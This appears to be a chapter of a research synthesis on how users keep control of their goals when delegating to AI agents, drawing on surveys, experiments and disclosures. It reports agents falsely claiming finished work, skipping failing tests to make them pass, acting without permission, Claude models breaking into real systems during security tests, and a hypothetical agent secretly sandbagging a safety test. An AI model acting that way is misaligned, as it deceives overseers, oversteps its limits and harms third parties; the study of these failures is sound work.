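Company records show what an agent did but seldom what its user had expected. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight communities on the discussion site Reddit, many of them about coding. A classifier found 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't want. The posts described 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 types, including these:

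| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported work it had not done | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% |
| Appeared to succeed but missed the purpose | 1.9% |

Most of these users knew what they wanted and complained about how the agent did it. False reports of finished work weaken users' control more than their share suggests, because they remove the user's reason to check. The behavior in the last row of the table comes closest to replacing the user's goal. For example, one user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped.

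The shares describe complaints rather than all uses of agents. People are more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a dull one, and they can't complain about failures they never noticed. The researchers therefore showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users, who each rated five types of failure. The types that people considered most serious, such as bypassing a security control, tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types).

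People who had experienced a failure thought it less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. Perhaps they had learned what to look for. But people who miss a failure will say they never had it, so those who report one must have noticed it. People's memories of failures are also unreliable. Before reading the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure, and nobody mentioned an overly flattering agent, although 13 of the 16 people who rated that type had encountered one.

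### Regretting an email that was fine

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, send messages and run commands on its user's computer. The students did five tasks with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
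|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 participants said the main risk was that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. Most still thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for people's regret about something an agent did well but without their authorisation. However, the email had the lowest rating for success, so its quality may explain some of the unease.

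One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for someone to review the text. The student had chosen the goal and the action, and missed only the chance to revise the message before it was sent.

The internship task is more worrying for control of goals because the students worried so little about it. The agent weighed salary, commuting, remote work and interesting projects for them, and few wanted it to ask first. They could ignore its recommendation, whereas they couldn't take back a sent email. But a recommendation can influence how people compare the options, as it did for some of the pilots. Someone who checks only the irreversible steps may already have let the agent decide her criteria.

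### What people say they want to keep

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed American adults, giving each person one task from each of nine areas of life and asking how much of each an AI system should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Travel tasks averaged 2.40 and communication tasks 2.37, while mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51. People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent or had already used AI for the task, and less when they feared that automation would make life less fulfilling.

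Respondents' written answers are less clear about control than the researchers' emphasis on "bounded autonomy" suggests. In about a quarter of the 2,156 usable answers, people wanted AI both to assist them and to carry out work itself. Only 8.8 per cent explicitly included a right to review, approve, choose or override. For example, one person wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Others may have taken such a right for granted or not thought about it.

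People can also want one thing and do another, like the student who told the agent to send the email but wanted to see it first. In a screening survey of 64 students for the OpenClaw study, only 6 per cent preferred to delegate fully, whereas the heaviest users of Claude Code let it run without approval in over 40 per cent of sessions. These are different people doing different work, so the comparison is weaker evidence and doesn't prove that anyone acted against a preference.

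### Means that nobody wanted

In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models' goal was to retrieve a secret hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario, and the instructions left the method open. Anthropic explained in a September assessment that it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

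The models kept to the goal in their instructions but failed in how they pursued it. The testers had relied on the simulation to make every method harmless, and it didn't. People who delegate ordinary tasks rely on unstated limits too. For example, someone who asks an agent to book a room in a full hotel doesn't think to tell it not to cancel a stranger's booking.

The false statement about the simulation is a partial excuse for the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case where that excuse doesn't apply, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The models in all these tests ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the cases don't show how released products behave.

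In the three cases that Anthropic disclosed, human review uncovered the break-ins only after they had happened. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation. Constellation Research quotes Anthropic as saying that it most wanted a model to recognise a real target and stop without being prompted, which happened in only some of the cases. Newer models may do better. In a test that OpenAI built after a similar incident, its GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time without its normal safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

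An agent could also depart from its user's wishes by doing too little. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, 4.5 per cent of the reported failures were cases in which an agent stopped before finishing the task. Those users could see that something was missing. But a researcher who asks an agent to write a safety test for other AI models might not notice if it deliberately does weaker work than it could and doesn't tell her.

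In this imagined case the researcher sets the goal, but the agent in effect limits how far that goal is pursued and gives her a poor result that looks like an honest failure. An open refusal would be better for her, because she could argue with it, change the task or give the work to someone else.

Approving each step would help the researcher little, because she could reject a bad action but couldn't easily see a better one that the agent left out. She might discover the shortfall by giving the agent many similar tasks and comparing the results. The woman who asks an agent for a single holiday with her uncle can't make that comparison. If the agent stops searching early and reports that nothing cheaper was available, she can discover this only by searching herself or asking someone else.

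## Which ways of working keep people in charge of the aims?

People can, for example, write down what they want before they see an agent's plan, or tell the agent which decisions to bring to them, instead of looking for its omissions afterwards. Researchers have proposed several such methods and tested some. Most of the tests measured whether people or agents got a task right, so we learn more from them about checking than about setting or revising a goal.

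### Writing down the criteria first

For the birthday trip, the woman typed only "get me to my uncle's birthday, and keep it cheap". A train for £18 that arrives at two fits that request well. It would look much worse if she had first written this list:

- Arrive by noon, because lunch is what matters.
- Spend at most £40.
- Avoid motorways.
- If something has to give, keep to the first.

The list helps her set her criteria and check the plan against them. In its last line, she decides what to sacrifice if no plan meets all three conditions, a choice the agent would otherwise make for her. Writing the list takes a couple of minutes. The main risk is that she treats it as final. She may realise only when she sees the agent's plans that she would rather go a day early, and she shouldn't reject that idea just because it isn't on her list.

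The flight-planning experiment gives this method little support, since pilots who could set limits for the computer's route chose the poor route almost as often as those who received an automatic suggestion. However, the limits could not include the most important criterion, distance from a growing storm. The die-roll experiments are more encouraging, because people who wrote a rule for each number asked for far less cheating than people who set a dial between accuracy and profit. This result comes closer to measuring control because it concerns what people asked for rather than how well they performed.

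### Seeing the best plan of each kind

After the flight-planning experiment, Smith and colleagues suggested that the computer could work out the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. They speculated that pilots would then have to look at the weather data, and might ask which route would be better if the forecast was wrong. Their experiment didn't test this design, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the computer's routes and overlook a better one.

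For the birthday trip, an agent might offer four plans (the figures are invented):

| Best plan of its kind | Arrives | Cost | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest train | 2 pm | £18 | She misses lunch |
| Early train | 11.40 am | £46 | It costs the most |
| Car, no motorways | 11.45 am | £23 | She has to leave at eight |
| Car, the evening before | Already there | £23 | She gives up her Friday evening |

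An agent that offered a single plan might well show her only the cheapest train. With all four plans in front of her, she can see that another £5 would get her there for lunch. If she turns one down, she still has the others. The last plan might even lead her to revise her goal, if she decides she would like an evening with her uncle as well as his birthday.

Routes around a storm can be grouped by which side they pass, but somebody has to decide what counts as a different kind of trip. If the agent sorted trips only by vehicle, it would find the best train and the best drive and might never suggest going the evening before. People may also compare the plans unfairly, as several pilots did when they ruled out a route because of a single fault. A table that lists the same things for every plan might help, though people would have more to read.

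Smith and colleagues also considered having the computer either warn pilots about a route too close to a developing storm or hide the route. Pilots can decide how much risk to accept if they get a warning, but not if the route is hidden.

Researchers could test whether seeing several plans instead of one helps people keep control of their aims. They could have people write down their criteria privately, show them either one plan or several, and compare their choices with those criteria.

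### Answering before the AI does

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept an AI's answer, for example by withholding the answer until they have committed to their own. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that these devices reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, and that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. It also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it.

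Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in which 552 American adults practised judging health claims. Some saw an AI's answer first, some saw the evidence first, and others practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without an AI answer. The researchers detected no advantage for the evidence-first group over the answer-first group. The groups differed in how much feedback they saw and whether they revised their judgments, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. Because the AI's judgments were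 always correct, the trial also couldn't show whether committing first helps people catch an AI's mistake.

Forcing functions can also target a plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council minutes. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans and carried it over into the drafts. People read the plan and the draft, rated how ready they were for use, and then answered one of these prompts:

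- *Assumptions.* What did the AI take for granted when it chose this step?
- *What if.* Which step is most critical, and what would happen if it changed or failed?

A third group answered both prompts, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. People who had thought about assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who had answered the "what if" prompt, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, that group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half the control group's. Because these results conflict, it is hard to say that the prompt helped. People who answered both prompts found them more helpful than people who answered only one did, but their feedback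 was not detectably more accurate.

In separate interviews with 12 people, one person noticed, while thinking about assumptions, that the plan favoured one group's point of view although the task hadn't asked for that. People need to notice this kind of choice to control their criteria, but the experiment scored participants only on spotting the planted errors.

At best, therefore, forcing functions keep people checking answers, and they require effort and reduce goodwill somewhat. Like the rewards and feedback in the cognitive surrender experiments, they are meant to get people to judge answers more carefully. None of these studies had people commit to an aim instead of an answer. The woman could commit to an aim by writing down what she would like to do at the weekend before an assistant starts finishing her sentences.

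### Planning together

An editable plan lets people correct an agent's approach without writing the whole plan themselves. *Cocoa* (2024) presents a document editor in which a user and an agent plan a task and carry it out together. The user can change, add or delete steps, or reassign them between herself and the agent.

In a laboratory study, users accepted most of the agent's proposed steps unchanged, but they edited 28 steps, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted 4. They also worked on the agent's output during execution significantly more often than with a comparison system, where they had to request changes by prompting. They spent slightly more of their time on planning. People did use their chances to steer, but we can't tell from these figures whether they left the other steps alone because they agreed with them or hadn't thought about them.

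Reassigning steps may be the most useful of these options for keeping control of a goal. Feng and colleagues point out that people may value doing some tasks themselves even when an agent could do them. The woman might let the agent find a cottage but choose the walks herself, because she expects to work out what her uncle would enjoy while choosing them.

The evidence on whether editing improves results is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people could better verify and steer an AI's data analysis when the system split the work into editable subgoals and assumptions. In He and colleagues' experiment, however, people who edited the agent's correct plan for an alarm often made it worse. Joint planning mainly preserves people's ability to make revisions, but it takes time and sometimes ruins a good plan.

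### Choosing which decisions need consent

A user can also decide in advance when the agent has to involve her. Of the five user roles that Feng and colleagues describe, the approver can name actions that need her permission before the agent starts, such as logging in to a website. They give the user one role for the whole task, but the woman could take a different one for each decision about the birthday trip:

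| Decision | Her role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to go, and on which day | Operator | Helps only when she asks |
| What to buy as a present | Collaborator | Drafts a list that she can edit |
| When to arrive, and by car or train | Consultant | Asks what matters to her and changes the plan to fit |
| Paying for a ticket | Approver | Waits for her permission |
| Watching for delays on the day | Observer | Works alone unless she switches it off |

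The difference between consultant and approver matters most for the user's control of her criteria. In Feng and colleagues' example of a research report, an agent that only needs approval picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, while one that consults her might ask what she wants from the report. For the trip, the first agent might ask, "Shall I book the train that arrives at two?" and the second might ask, "Is it more important to be there for lunch or to save money?" People may not think to request the second kind of question, and few of the students who tested OpenClaw wanted it for the internship task.

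Agents don't always respect a request for consent. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-operating agents, with other AI systems playing the users. On tasks that called for an action, agents asked a question in 78 per cent of cases when the user wanted to review first, and in 16 per cent when the user told them to act. The instruction made a large difference, but agents still asked nothing in about a fifth of cases where the user wanted to review first.

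Feng and colleagues haven't tested their framework with users. They leave open how an agent can identify consequential actions and how to keep people from approving requests without reading them. They propose measuring an agent's autonomy by how little help it needs to complete a set of tasks. That measures performance, because an agent that guessed its user's criteria and finished the job would count as highly autonomous even if the user would have liked a say.

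### Asking what the user meant

The woman may not know in advance which decisions will matter, so it would help if the agent noticed gaps in her request and asked about them. According to the overview in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), vague requests make agents perform worse, and clarification recovers part of the loss. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an underspecified goal would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points but would also require more computing. The gain was much larger when part of the goal was missing than when the goal was ambiguous. Clarification did less to stop agents from breaking constraints, so an agent that asked about lunch might still take the motorway.

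Agents seldom ask a question when a user leaves out a requirement. In *PersonaCUABench*, which uses simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0 per cent of such cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, and no other model in more than 5 per cent. Of all 609 questions, only 24 per cent were about something the user had left out, while 53 per cent were about something the user had already said. Across attempts at the same task, four models did better when they asked a question and five did worse. These mixed results were partly due to the simulated users, because 9 per cent of their answers contradicted the task.

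Training can help agents judge when to ask for clarification. The method in *CLEAT* (2026) led an agent to ask for it on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and the agent judged correctly whether to ask in about 84 per cent of all cases, vague or clear. But on the software tasks in *Asking What Matters* (2026), results often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew. A model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions did about as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

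Good questions help people keep control of setting a goal, but they also interrupt. These tests, however, measure whether an agent asks and whether it then completes the task. A simulated user's requirements exist before the conversation starts and the agent has to discover them, whereas a real person may change her mind because of the question. If the agent asks the woman whether she needs to be there for lunch, she may realise that lunch is the reason she is going. A test of control would have to count that as a success even if she hadn't mentioned lunch in her first request.

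### A developer's rule

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should also help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals.

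These two aims can conflict, because a model that looks beyond a literal request might replace it with one it thinks is better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the spec's answer, which is that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. By this standard, the scripted assistant that quietly turned people's cancellation letter into a suspension was wrong to do so, even if many of them preferred the suspension afterwards.

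Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the Spec also lets a model helping someone compare job offers use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. When a user's instructions conflict, the model should normally follow the later one. Someone who has told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse can still get a cake by saying that she is overriding the earlier rule. If she just asks for a cake, the model should check first. OpenAI's rule makes goals easier to revise but also harder to protect from passing temptations, and Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, as Ulysses did.

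The Spec states what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company says its current models don't yet fully reflect it.

### When more involvement makes things worse

People who take a larger part in planning may plan badly. Two of the pilots who sketched their own routes to San Antonio each needed six attempts to settle on one. Some pilots planned the start of the flight with the forecast weather map when they needed the current one, apparently without noticing. Smith and colleagues still think it is too simplistic to tell designers to keep people involved by avoiding automation. Feng and colleagues add that when a task is too complex for users to follow, they may introduce errors the agent would have avoided on its own.

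Some people also don't want to be more involved. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, some wanted AI to do an entire task alone. Of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, one complained that the "what if" prompt interrupted their thinking, and two would rather not have prompts in everyday tools.

Leaving everything to the end also takes effort. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) argues that a finished recommendation gives people a review task that is separate from their own reasoning and gets harder as the decision becomes more complex. In one of the studies it describes, people relied too much on the AI, and more so the longer they used it. Someone who skips the early questions to save effort may therefore have more to check later and be less inclined to check it.

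Which parts people do probably matters more than how much they do. The woman knows whether lunch with her uncle is worth another £5, and the agent can only guess. But she has never seen the station where she changes trains, and the agent knows how long the change takes. If she shortens the connection to save a few minutes, she may miss lunch.
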